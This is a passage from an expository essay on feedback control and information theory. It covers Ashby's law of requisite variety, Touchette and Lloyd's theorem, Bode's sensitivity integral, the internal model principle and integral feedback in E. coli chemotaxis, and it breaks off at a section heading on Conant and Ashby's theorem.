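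Recovering them requires readings close enough together to track the outcome's changes. In Kennaway's plots of the capacitor's voltage against current, closely spaced readings trace visible curves, but readings form a shapeless cloud when the interval between them is longer than the second or so over which the voltage stays correlated with its past values. Each voltage is then unrelated to the one before it, and the change between two readings no longer indicates the current at either. No measure of dependence can recover the link from these readings, because they don't contain the information.

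The control loop loses almost as much information. If an observer reads the outcome every two seconds for the full 1,000 seconds, the 500 readings together carry about 0.7 bits about the disturbance at those moments, less than the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The observer would learn much more from averages than from isolated readings, because the average outcome over two seconds, multiplied by 2k, equals the change in the action over that time with its sign reversed, which is nearly the change in the disturbance.

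Measurement noise damages a different part of the record, obscuring slow drifts in the disturbance much more than short-term changes. Suppose the observer uses a separate thermometer that takes a reading every thousandth of a second, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. The reconstruction adds these errors and multiplies the sum by the gain. The reconstructed change in the disturbance is off by about 0.03 after one second and by about 1 after 1,000 seconds, compared with the disturbance's standard deviation of 1. A constant bias is worse, since one of only 0.001 would cause an error of 1 within ten seconds. An observer who knew how the disturbance usually behaved could filter out some of the accumulated error, but not all of it.

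Reading the controller's own sensor avoids the accumulation. The controller acts on that sensor's readings, errors included, so the observer can work out exactly what it did. The reconstructed disturbance is then wrong only by the sensor's current error, plus a fixed offset for the unknown start. Sensor errors still make control of the water worse, because the controller responds to false readings as if they were real. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists feeding measurement noise into the system among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the risk of instability.

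### The part of a disturbance that no feedback can remove

According to the formulas for the integrating loop, a high enough gain could make the outcome as steady as anyone likes, but only if the controller responds without delay. A controller that acts on past errors can oppose only the part of the disturbance that it can predict from those errors.

Take a disturbance that changes in steps, each time keeping nine-tenths of its previous value and adding fresh noise:

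D_t = 0.9 D_(t−1) + ε_t.

If D has a variance of 1, the noise must have a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. When the controller chooses its action for step t, it knows the previous outcome and its own previous action, and subtracting one from the other gives D_(t−1). Its best action is −0.9 D_(t−1), which leaves

Y_t = ε_t.

The outcome is fresh noise with a standard deviation of √0.19 = 0.436. That noise is also part of the current disturbance, so the correlation between D and Y is 0.436. If the disturbance keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step, the correlation falls to 0.141.

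Engineers call this minimum-variance control. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, defines it as choosing the action that minimises the expected squared distance between outcome and target, and points out that the designer needs a model of the disturbance as well as of the system. In the ideal case, only the newest noise remains in the outcome, as *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* (2022) describes, following Åström's work of 1970. A longer delay leaves more behind, because the controller has to predict further ahead. With the same two disturbances, the best outcome correlates with the disturbance as follows:

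| Steps before an observation can affect the outcome | D keeps 90% per step | D keeps 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.427 |

These are the correlations when control keeps the outcome as steady as possible, and a worse controller can produce a lower correlation. If the controller in the first example overcorrects, with an action of −1.11 D_(t−1), the correlation drops to zero, but the outcome's variance rises from 0.19 to 0.235. The noisy heater showed the same tradeoff between keeping the outcome steady and removing its correlation with the disturbance.

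Could a cleverer controller do better than 0.19? *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* proves that none can, including neural networks and other controllers that learn. Every past outcome is a product of past disturbances and the starting state, and so is any action that a controller computes from those outcomes. Once that past is fixed, the action is a fixed number. Adding a fixed number to the disturbance shifts it without making it any less uncertain. The resulting lower limit is

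var Y ≥ 2^(2h) / (2πe),

where h is the entropy of the current disturbance given all the earlier ones, in the version of entropy for continuous variables. For the Gaussian example, the limit is exactly 0.19. The proof assumes that the controller learns about each disturbance only after it has affected the outcome. The winning player in Ashby's table game sees the row before moving, so this limit doesn't apply there.

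Fang (2014), in *Three laws of feedback systems*, states a related result in terms of the entropy rate, the new uncertainty that a signal adds at each step. In a feedback loop of this kind, the outcome's entropy rate can never be lower than the disturbance's. In the example, the regulator cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19 by removing the part of each disturbance that carries over from the last, but the amount of new randomness per step stays the same. The outcome looks like patternless noise, and one reading carries only 0.15 bits about the current disturbance. But anyone who knows the carry-over factor of 0.9 and has the complete record can add up the noise terms and rebuild the disturbance.

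A disturbance that is pure noise, with each value independent of the earlier ones, has no predictable part. Fang shows that when this noise is Gaussian, feedback cannot reduce the outcome's variance. The best policy is to do nothing, and the outcome then has a correlation of 1 with the disturbance.

### Bode's integral and the waterbed

Engineers had found the same limit earlier, in a different form. They describe a loop by its sensitivity, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at a given frequency. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that the loop removes nine-tenths of the oscillation, and a sensitivity of 2 means that the loop doubles it. Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies. The total is zero if the system is stable without feedback and the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness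 Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*). Under those conditions, a loop that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere.

The best controller for the disturbance that keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next has this pattern. The outcome is D_t − 0.9 D_(t−1). If the disturbance is constant, a tenth of it gets through. If it flips sign at every step, the controller always pushes the wrong way and the outcome is 1.9 times the disturbance. The logarithm of this factor averages zero over all frequencies. Amplifying fast variation to reduce slow variation is still worthwhile here, because this disturbance has 361 times as much power at the slowest frequency as at the fastest. Pure noise has equal power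 at every frequency, so the same exchange would gain nothing.

The constraint is worse for systems that are unstable without feedback, because the total is above zero. Grauer revisits the control engineer Gunter Stein's analysis of the X-29, an experimental aircraft that would have pitched out of control without its flight computer. On Stein's figures, the sensitivity had to reach at least 1.7 over a wide band of frequencies, compared with about 1.08 for a stable aircraft. Grauer questions how Stein chose the upper end of that band, but the choice affects the numbers and not the trade-off.

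The loop in Kennaway's first simulation has no waterbed effect, because it reduces disturbances at every frequency. Chen's *Principles of Feedback Design* gives a more general form of Bode's theorem that covers this case. When the loop's response falls off only in inverse proportion to frequency, the total can be negative, and for this loop it is −πk/2. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the system is with feedback than without it. Without feedback, nothing in Kennaway's loop restores the outcome, so the difference in speed equals the gain k. But Chen notes that the response of practical mechanical systems usually falls off at least as fast as in this loop, and often faster. When it falls off faster, the waterbed effect returns.

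Delay also brings the correlation back, because corrections to fast oscillations arrive out of step and add to them. Kennaway finds that a delay between the action and its effect changes the correlations and the rejection ratio little as long as the loop is stable, which requires a gain below about one divided by the delay. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) gives the exact limit for an integrating loop as π/2 divided by the delay. A delay of a tenth of a second would therefore keep the gain below 15.7, which would reduce the rejection ratio against Kennaway's disturbance from 23.2 to less than 4. The correlation between disturbance and outcome would no longer equal one divided by that ratio, because the delayed action is correlated with the outcome.

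## How much information the controller's action must carry

A heater that keeps a bath at a steady temperature must deliver more heat after a cold flask is put in than after a warm one. Its action must therefore vary to suit the disturbance. Ashby turned this observation into a limit on what any regulator can achieve, which also gives the number of bits about the disturbance that the action must carry.

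### The law of requisite variety

Ashby begins with tables like the one in his letter game. One has nine rows for the disturbances and three columns for the regulator's actions, and no letter occurs twice in the same column. Suppose the regulator tries to get the letter *k* every time. Each column contains *k* at most once, so the regulator can get *k* in at most three rows. The same limit applies to every other letter, so the nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes. In any table of this kind, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of actions.

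Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Ashby uses the word variety for the number of distinct possibilities, usually measured by its logarithm. His law of requisite variety is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the regulator's moves. He summarizes this as "variety can destroy variety". The law follows from how letters can be arranged in a rectangle, so no new device could violate it.

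He then proves a version for entropies, which also covers disturbances with unequal probabilities. The rule against repeated letters becomes the assumption that, with the action known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(Y|A) ≥ H(D|A).

The joint entropy of D and A splits in two ways, depending on which variable comes first:

H(D) + H(A|D) = H(A) + H(D|A).

Putting H(Y|A) in place of H(D|A) can only make the right-hand side larger. Knowing the action cannot make the outcome more uncertain on average, so replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) can only make it larger again. Rearranging gives

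H(Y) ≥ H(D) + H(A|D) − H(A).

If the disturbance fully determines the action, H(A|D) is zero and the limit simplifies to H(D) − H(A). Varied actions alone don't steady the outcome, although this shorter form can seem to imply that they do. In the letter game, a player who draws a column at random has an action entropy of 1.585 bits, as large as the disturbance's, but does nothing to steady the outcome. The full formula accounts for this because H(A|D) is also 1.585 bits and cancels H(A), leaving a limit of H(D).

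### The exact balance

The difference H(A) − H(A|D) is the mutual information between disturbance and action, so Ashby's last line is equivalent to H(Y) ≥ H(D) − I(D;A). Variation in the action lowers this bound on the outcome's entropy only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance.

The inequality becomes sharper if D and A together determine Y, and different disturbances always give different outcomes under the same action. Once the action is known, each disturbance then corresponds to exactly one outcome, and the two are equally uncertain:

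H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) = H(D|A) = H(D) − I(D;A).

The gap on the left, between H(Y) and H(Y|A), is the information that action and outcome share. Filling it in gives an equation:

H(Y) = H(D) − I(D;A) + I(A;Y).

If the outcome is independent of the action, the last term is zero and every bit in the action removes a bit from the outcome.

The winning player in the letter game reduces H(Y) to zero, so the action must carry all 1.585 bits about the row. But an action can carry that much information without reducing H(Y). If a player responds to rows 1, 2 and 3 with α, β and γ, the outcomes are *b*, *c* and *a*, which vary as much as they would without any regulation. In this case, I(A;Y) is also 1.585 bits.

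A player who can only tell whether the row is 3 falls in between. This player might choose α for rows 1 and 2 and γ for row 3, which produces *b*, *a* and *a*. The action carries 0.918 bits, so the lower limit on the outcome entropy is 0.667 bits. The actual entropy is 0.918 bits, because the action still gives 0.252 bits about the outcome. No other choice of columns gives a lower entropy with the same information about the row, so the limit can't always be reached.

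### Bits per sample in a feedback loop

The balance also holds for temperatures if the continuous version of entropy replaces H. When Y = D + A and the action is fixed, the outcome is just the disturbance shifted by a constant, and a shift doesn't change its uncertainty. If the variables are Gaussian and the outcome is uncorrelated with the action, I(A;Y) is zero, and what remains is

I(D;A) = log₂(sd(D) / sd(Y)).

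With a constant target, the action carries the logarithm of the rejection ratio, and each doubling of the ratio takes one more bit. The outcome carries less and less:

| Rejection ratio | Bits about D in the action | Bits about D in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.007 |
| 23.2 | 4.5 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.00007 |

The third row is Kennaway's first simulation, in which a single reading of the action carries over three thousand times as much information about the disturbance as a single reading of the outcome.

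If the outcome does correlate with the action, the logarithm of the ratio is only the minimum information the action must carry. The heater that settles at A = −99Y has a ratio of 100, so its action must carry at least 6.6 bits. Without noise, the action carries unlimited information because it is an exact multiple of the disturbance.

One reading of the action carries 4.5 bits about the disturbance at the same moment. A reading taken a thousandth of a second later also carries 4.5 bits, but nearly all of them repeat the first reading. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, show how to count information over repeated actions. Information reduces a system's entropy only if earlier actions had not already supplied it, so the total is the sum, over all steps, of the mutual information given all the previous actions.

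For the disturbance that keeps 99 per cent of its value from step to step, each action under the best control carries 2.83 bits about the disturbance's current value, but an observer who already has the earlier actions gains only 0.49 bits from the new one. A hundred actions therefore supply about 52 bits in total, not 283.

Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a ship's telegraph can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they can carry about 6.3 bits per second. Since this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the variation in gusts, traffic and shoals must normally amount to at most about 6.3 bits per second, counting only differences that call for a different order from the bridge.

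### Disturbances that need no separate answer

The rule against repeated letters forces the regulator to answer every disturbance differently. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) treats this demand for a unique reaction as a key limitation of the law, and argues that a regulator capable of a large-scale response can work from a coarse description of its surroundings. For example, an automatic pilot can treat ten different gusts as one disturbance if they all need the same movement of the controls.

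Ashby makes some allowance for this. If a letter can occur up to k times in a column, the lower limit on the outcome's variety falls by log k. In one of his tables, column γ gives *a* in rows 1 to 4, and column β gives *a* in row 5. A regulator whose target is *a* can always get it by playing γ against the first four rows and β against the fifth. If the rows are equally likely, the disturbance has an entropy of 2.32 bits, but the action carries only 0.72. The table absorbs the other 1.6 bits, because the regulator doesn't have to tell the first four rows apart.

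*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) gives an extended law, which it credits to Aulin-Ahmavaara's work of 1979:

H(Y) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B.

B is the buffering, the variety that the system absorbs passively. The paper treats H(A) as the variety of available actions and H(A|D) as the regulator's ignorance of which one to use. Since H(A|D) − H(A) = −I(D;A), the buffering and the action's information about the disturbance must together account for any variety in the disturbance that doesn't reach the outcome.

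The problem of counting is less serious for temperatures. A finer thermometer distinguishes more disturbances and more outcomes. Once its divisions are small compared with the remaining error, each further refinement adds equally to H(D) and H(Y), so their difference remains the logarithm of the rejection ratio.

### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

Some actions reduce uncertainty by themselves. Draining a bath leaves it empty, however much water it held. Other systems become more uncertain whatever the controller does. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit that covers both. A system starts in an uncertain state X, the controller takes an action that may depend on X, and the system ends in state Y. They write C for the controller's state, which selects the action, and X′ for the final state. With A and Y in their place, the theorem is

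H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;A).

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction the controller achieves in a closed loop, where its action can depend on the state. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller, which acts without regard to the state, could achieve from any initial distribution of states. I(X;A) is the information the controller has about the state when it acts. Each bit of this information can add at most one bit to the entropy reduction, which is why they call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game".

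The proof, which *Proof Explained* goes through step by step, rests on looking at one action at a time. Among all the occasions when the controller takes a particular action, it does the same as an open-loop controller that always takes that action. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, but ΔH_open is the maximum over all distributions, so it still applies. Averaging over the actions gives

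H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_open.

Since H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), it is also at least H(X|A) − ΔH_open. Replacing H(X|A) with H(X) − I(X;A) gives the theorem.

A controller that tries to set a single bit to 0 by flipping it whenever its sensor reads 1 can reach this limit. Neither flipping the bit nor leaving it alone reduces uncertainty by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1 and the sensor is wrong one time in a hundred, the reading carries 0.919 bits of information, the same as a symbol on Shannon's line. The bit's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.081 bits, a reduction of 0.919 bits, which equals the limit.

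An action can also carry information about the initial state without reducing errors. Suppose the bit starts as 1 one time in ten and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. In a hundred trials, the controller will on average correct nine of the ten bits that start as 1 and wrongly flip nine of the ninety that start as 0. Ten bits end up wrong, as many as without the controller, although the action carries 0.21 bits of information about the initial state.

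### One bit can be worth more than it seems

*Proof Explained* uses a guessing game to explain why ΔH_open allows for any initial distribution, not just the one the controller actually faces. The state is a string of five bits, which the controller has to guess. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, while a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000. ΔH_open is zero for this game.

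Suppose there are two possible strings, equally likely. A controller that sees which one it is can always produce 00000, reducing the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A controller that cannot see it does best by always guessing the same string, but it is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to 3.48 bits. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because its baseline is an entropy reduction of zero, not the −2.48 bits that an open-loop controller achieves from this starting distribution.

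An observer can also use the theorem to infer a minimum amount of information from the outcomes alone. Suppose all 32 strings are equally likely, and the controller sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1. It is right half the time, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 3.48. An observer who measured this reduction could conclude that the action carries at least 1.52 bits about the string, although it carries 4. If the observer offers only strings that end in 1, the controller is always right. The entropy then falls by 4 bits, so the minimum equals the amount the action carries.

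### How the theorem extends Ashby's law

Ashby's disturbance comes from outside and his outcome is a separate variable, whereas X and Y in the theorem are states of the same system before and after the action. The two results coincide when each action rearranges the possible states without merging any. ΔH_open is then zero, and the theorem becomes Ashby's inequality with X in place of D. Actions that merge states make ΔH_open positive, which corresponds to Ashby's allowance for repeated letters.

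ΔH_open can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd show this with a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step. If every available action at least doubles the range of possible states, the controller needs at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, even without any outside disturbance.

Their original proof treats the system, the controller and the surroundings as a closed whole with constant total entropy. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) similarly describes Ashby's law as essentially a formulation of the second law of thermodynamics.

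### When the action looks uninformative too

With a constant outcome, the action reveals the disturbance by itself. A moving target can hide the disturbance there as well. Let D and G be independent fair bits, and let the outcome be Y = D xor A, where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The controller makes the outcome equal the target by choosing A = D xor G:

| D | G | A = D xor G | Y = D xor A |
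|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Control is perfect because the outcome Y always equals the target G. For each value of the disturbance D, the action A and the outcome each take the values 0 and 1 once, so I(D;A) and I(D;Y) are both zero. But A xor Y equals D in every row, so the action and outcome together determine the disturbance. The target works like the key in a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with random bits. The action is the disturbance encrypted with that key, and the outcome decrypts it because it equals the target.

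This doesn't violate Ashby's law, because the outcome keeps its full bit of entropy. The controller holds the error constant instead. To do that, its action must carry one bit about D xor G, the combination it has to cancel, but the action need not carry any information about D alone.

The general rule follows from the same assumption as before. If the action and the outcome together determine the disturbance, then

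H(D) = I(D;Y) + I(D;A|Y),

where the last term is the information that the action adds for someone who already has the outcome. Whatever is missing from the outcome must appear in that term. When the outcome is constant, knowing it adds nothing, so I(D;A|Y) is the same as I(D;A) and the action alone reveals everything. In the xor example, I(D;A) is zero but I(D;A|Y) is one bit.

The rule holds even when regulation fails. When the player in the letter game draws columns at random, the column and the letter together always identify the row, but neither does alone.

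When the outcome is the sum of the action and the disturbance, a moving target only partly hides the disturbance. In Kennaway's simulation with a target that varies as much as the disturbance, the action's correlation with the disturbance is about −0.72. The action carries about 0.5 bits of information about the disturbance, compared with 4.5 when the target is fixed. If the target varied ten times as widely as the disturbance, the action would carry about 0.007 bits. Subtracting the action from the outcome would still recover the disturbance exactly.

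### What the bounds leave open

Ashby's proof holds regardless of how D, A and Y are causally related, so it does not show how the information reached the action. Kennaway's integrating controller receives only the error and never measures the disturbance, yet its action carries 4.5 bits of information about the disturbance. An action can carry such information even without a sensor. For example, if a technician puts a cold flask in a heated bath at nine every morning, a timer could turn up the heat at nine.

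A causal conclusion needs further assumptions. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure information by intervening at random on one part of a system and recording how another part responds. For a task with a binary sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, they derive a minimum for the information that successful regulation requires. This minimum applies when the challenges are unpredictable, require different responses and have no other causal route to the output. It does not apply to the heater on a timer, because the flasks arrive on schedule.

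The bounds also don't require the controller to represent the disturbance explicitly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* argues that a successful regulator very probably shares information with the world it regulates, but shared information can take many forms. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that, under Conant and Ashby's result, an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first reconstructs the system's variables and then acts on them, but it need not actually reconstruct them.

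An action can also carry information without achieving the intended goal. LuValle and colleagues construct two controllers with identical information profiles, only one of which succeeds at the task. Similarly, in the letter game, a player who answers rows 1, 2 and 3 with α, γ and β gets *b* every time. As with the winning player, the action carries the full 1.585 bits and the outcome never varies, but this player loses every game because the target is *a*.

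## How a controller that sees only errors remembers the disturbance

In Kennaway's first simulation, all 4.5 bits of information that the action carried about the disturbance had to reach the controller through an error that stayed close to zero. A controller can do this by amplifying the error or by summing it over time. Summing requires a memory to store the running total, which comes to track the disturbance as the outcome stops doing so.

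### Ashby's argument against perfect feedback

Ashby argued that no regulator driven by error can be perfect. His argument uses the table game with one rule changed. The disturbance still picks a row, but the player no longer sees which, and must choose the column using a fixed rule that assigns one to each outcome letter, for example β for *a*, γ for *b* and α for *c*. Since the column also helps to determine the letter, the game settles on a column that produces the letter to which the rule assigns that column.

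Ashby states the result without the formal proof, which is short. If two rows settled on the same letter, the rule would select the same column for both, and that column would contain the letter twice. But no letter occurs twice in a column of Ashby's table, so each row settles on a different letter, and the outcome varies as much as the disturbance. With the example rule, rows 1, 2 and 3 settle on *a*, *b* and *c*. The player wins a third of the games, as often as someone who always plays α, and no other rule would let the player win more often.

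Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, went further and called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If someone drives ice-cold air past the animal, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin sense the cold and trigger the heating early. Conant and Ashby regard the error-driven reflex as a reserve. But the rise in brain temperature means that the early response overshoots, which only a sensor for the temperature inside the animal can detect.

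### Small errors against large ones

In the table game, a player who misses *a* has lost, whichever other letter comes up. Many real outcomes lie on a scale instead. In Ashby's example, a land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it turns back halfway, it survives with some discomfort. Feedback can work in such cases because small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

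The heater with A = −99Y works this way. Each disturbance still leaves a different error, as the proof requires, but the error is only a hundredth of the disturbance. A disturbance of 8 °C leaves the water 0.08 °C too warm and sets the heater's action to −7.92 °C, where a negative action means less heat than usual. The error has to last as long as the disturbance, because nothing else keeps the action at −7.92 °C. If the error disappeared, the action would return to zero and the water would become the full 8 °C too warm.

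### A memory that holds the disturbance

A controller with memory can do without the lasting error. Suppose that the disturbance stays at 8 °C and that the controller changes its stored action at each step by half the latest outcome:

Y_t = D + A_t,  A_(t+1) = A_t − 0.5 Y_t,  A_0 = 0.

This is the integrating loop in discrete steps, and its memory M is the stored value of A. The outcome halves at each step, while the action approaches −8.

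Suppose D could have been any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, each equally likely, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. An observer reads the outcome and the action on displays that drop everything after the decimal point.

| Step | Outcome for D = 8 | Action for D = 8 | Bits about D in the outcome display | Bits about D in the action display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
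| 2 | 2 | −6 | 1.41 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1 | −7 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 3 |

By step 4, the outcome display shows zero for every possible disturbance, and the action display shows exactly which disturbance is present. Erasing the controller's memory at that point would reset the action to zero and bring back the 8 °C error, although nothing outside the controller had changed. The outcome would then go through 8, 4, 2 and 1 again as the controller rebuilt its memory.

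Ashby's proof doesn't cover this controller because the controller's action depends on all the earlier outcomes as well as the present one. An outcome of zero can therefore occur with an action of −8 on one day and −3 on another. The controller does stop receiving information about the disturbance as the error disappears, but by then the earlier errors have provided enough information to counter it.

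The controller still gets its information only through errors in the outcome. The errors 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on add up to 16, and half of 16 is the 8 °C that the memory has to hold. For any gain k at which the loop settles, the errors must add up to D/k. With a gain of 1, there is a single error of 8 °C, and the outcome then stays at zero. With a gain of 1.5, the outcomes run 8, −4, 2, −1, and with a gain above 2, each error is larger than the last. No gain removes the first error, so Ashby was right that feedback can't be perfect from the start.

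As in the continuous loop, once the outcome has settled, it responds only to changes in the disturbance. If the disturbance drops from 8 to 5 °C, the outcome jumps to −3 and then returns towards zero as the stored action moves to −5.

A memory that leaks brings Ashby's difficulty back. Suppose the stored action loses a tenth of its value at every step:

A_(t+1) = 0.9 A_t − 0.5 Y_t.

The loop then settles with an outcome of 1.33 °C and an action of −6.67 °C, because a steady error has to replace what leaks from the memory. With a leak of 1 per cent, the steady error is 0.16 °C. The controller can hold the outcome exactly on target only if its memory does not leak.

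### Which memory suits which disturbance

A controller that adds up errors is suited to constant disturbances. Suppose instead that the disturbance runs through 8, 0, −8, 0 and then repeats. A controller could use the fact that each value is minus the value two steps earlier. It can work out the earlier disturbance as Y_(t−2) − A_(t−2), so it should choose

A_t = Y_(t−2) − A_(t−2).

From the third step on, the outcome is zero. The rule then reduces to A_t = −A_(t−2), and the controller goes on producing 8, 0, −8, 0 by itself without any error to guide it. Each of the two controllers fails on the other's disturbance:

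| Controller | Outcome when D is always 8 | Outcome when D repeats 8, 0, −8, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up errors, gain 0.5 | approaches 0 | repeats 9.6, −3.2, −9.6, 3.2 |
| Repeats the disturbance of two steps ago with its sign changed | stays at 16 | stays at 0 |

The wrong memory is worse than no control here. Without a controller, the outcome would be 8 in the first case and swing between −8 and 8 in the second.

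Control theorists call the general result the internal model principle. As Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, states it, a system that brings its error to zero for every signal in some class must contain a part that can generate all those signals. For constant signals that part is typically an integrator, whose stored value stays where it is when no error comes in. For sine waves of one frequency ω it is an oscillator with the same frequency, which obeys

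dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −ω²x₁.

In both cases, once the error is zero, the controller's input carries no information about what to do, yet its action must keep cancelling the disturbance. The controller therefore has to generate the signal itself. The principle specifies only the kind of signal, such as a constant or a wave of a certain frequency. Past errors determine the level of the constant, or the size and timing of the wave.

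The principle also has a short derivation for constant signals. If the loop amplifies a steady error by a factor L, the outcome settles at D/(1 + L). For the heater with A = −99Y, L is 99 and a hundredth of the disturbance remains. The remainder is zero only if L is infinite, as it is for an integrator, because even a tiny steady error makes an integrator's output grow without limit. The post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* derives the principle this way, from a standard formula for the long-run value of a signal, and treats it as close to trivial. The mathematics is simple for linear systems, but many working regulators don't meet the principle's conditions.

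### The conditions of the internal model principle

Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version of the internal model principle in the 1970s. It applies to linear systems and requires the controller to keep working when the rest of the system changes arbitrarily. Sontag points out that the principle would be false without some such requirement, because a system whose output is zero for every input needs no internal model.

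In the bath, a feedforward heater that measures D and cancels it exactly needs no memory. But if the heater weakens and delivers only 95 per cent of the intended effect, 5 per cent of every disturbance is never corrected. An integrating controller with the same weakened heater keeps adjusting until the error is gone. For a disturbance of 8 °C, its stored action settles at −8.42. The memory therefore holds the setting that cancels the disturbance, which matches the disturbance in size only if the heater is accurate.

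*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) extends the principle to systems with several inputs and outputs and gives a necessary and sufficient condition. The proof that an internal model is necessary uses only moving targets, so a controller needs an internal model even if nothing disturbs the system. If the target is fixed and there are only disturbances, the condition may be stronger than necessary. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, no complete equivalent exists for nonlinear systems without extra assumptions about their structure.

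Sontag's own theorem covers some nonlinear systems and replaces the robustness requirement with a requirement that the output react to sudden changes in the input. It also doesn't divide the system into a controller and the thing it controls. That division can be misleading, as Kennaway's water tank shows. The float valve has no memory, yet after someone lowers a block into the tank, the level returns exactly to target. The record of the disturbance is the amount of water, which falls by the volume of the block. A constant leak, however, leaves a lasting error, because the valve stays open only while the level is below target.

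In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question two assumptions in Hepburn and Wonham's more abstract version of the principle. One is that the controller stops responding to its input once the system is on target. This is reasonable if the target is a single exact value and there is no noise. But a controller keeping a noisy temperature between two limits must react continually, so the assumption fails for most real thermostats.

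The other assumption is that, when the system is on target, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to motivate. Two integrating heaters in the same bath would violate it, because a disturbance of 8 °C could leave them at −4 and −4 or at −7 and −1, depending on their past. If only this assumption fails, the controller is still a model under their analysis, but of the whole system, including itself, rather than of the environment alone.

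### How a bacterium keeps its record

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as a nutrient rises, the cell tumbles less often and so keeps its direction for longer. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling rate returns to its old value within minutes, a process called adaptation. Someone who watched only the tumbling of an adapted cell could not tell how much attractant surrounded it. The cell's receptors hold that record, because enzymes attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to them, and the receptors carry more of these tags when the concentration is high.

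Sontag analyses a simplified model of these receptors. Let F be the concentration of free receptors, B that of receptors with attractant bound to them, and D the concentration of attractant:

dF/dt = a₁ − a₂F + a₃B − a₄FD

dB/dt = a₅ − a₆B + a₄FD

The outcome is the receptors' total activity, Y = a₂F + (a₆ − a₃)B, which controls the tumbling. Let M = F + B. Adding the two equations gives

dM/dt = (a₁ + a₅) − Y.

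The right-hand side is the error, with a₁ + a₅ as the target. M therefore adds up past errors, as the integrating thermostat's memory does, although no single part of the cell looks like a controller. M stops changing only when the activity is back on target.

Suppose, for illustration, that a₆ is 1.25 and all the other constants are 1. The settled values are then:

| Attractant D | Activity Y | Memory M |
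|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 6.9 |

The activity is the same at all three concentrations, but M differs, so the concentration can be inferred from M. This record becomes coarser as the concentration rises. Raising the concentration from 0 to 5 increases M by 2.7, but raising it from 5 to 20 increases M by only 1.6, and no concentration can raise M above 8.

The target depends only on the constants a₁ and a₅. Changing how strongly the attractant binds would change M but not the activity to which the cell returns. Changing a₁ or a₅ would move the target, but the cell would still return exactly to the new target after each change in attractant. Barkai and Leibler proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1997. Alon and colleagues tested it in 1999 by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt varied strongly,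 but the precision of the return did not. Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that the mechanism amounts to integral feedback.

The robustness condition of Francis and Wonham fits this case badly. As Sontag explains, it would require the cell to adapt perfectly even if attractant molecules acted directly on the tumbling machinery in some arbitrary way, which would be difficult to test, so Sontag prefers a condition about detecting changes. A car's cruise control should ideally keep its passengers from noticing a hill at all, but a bacterium has to react when the concentration changes. Its tumbling changes briefly, and this temporary error carries it towards food before its tumbling returns to normal.

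### Conant and Ashby's theorem

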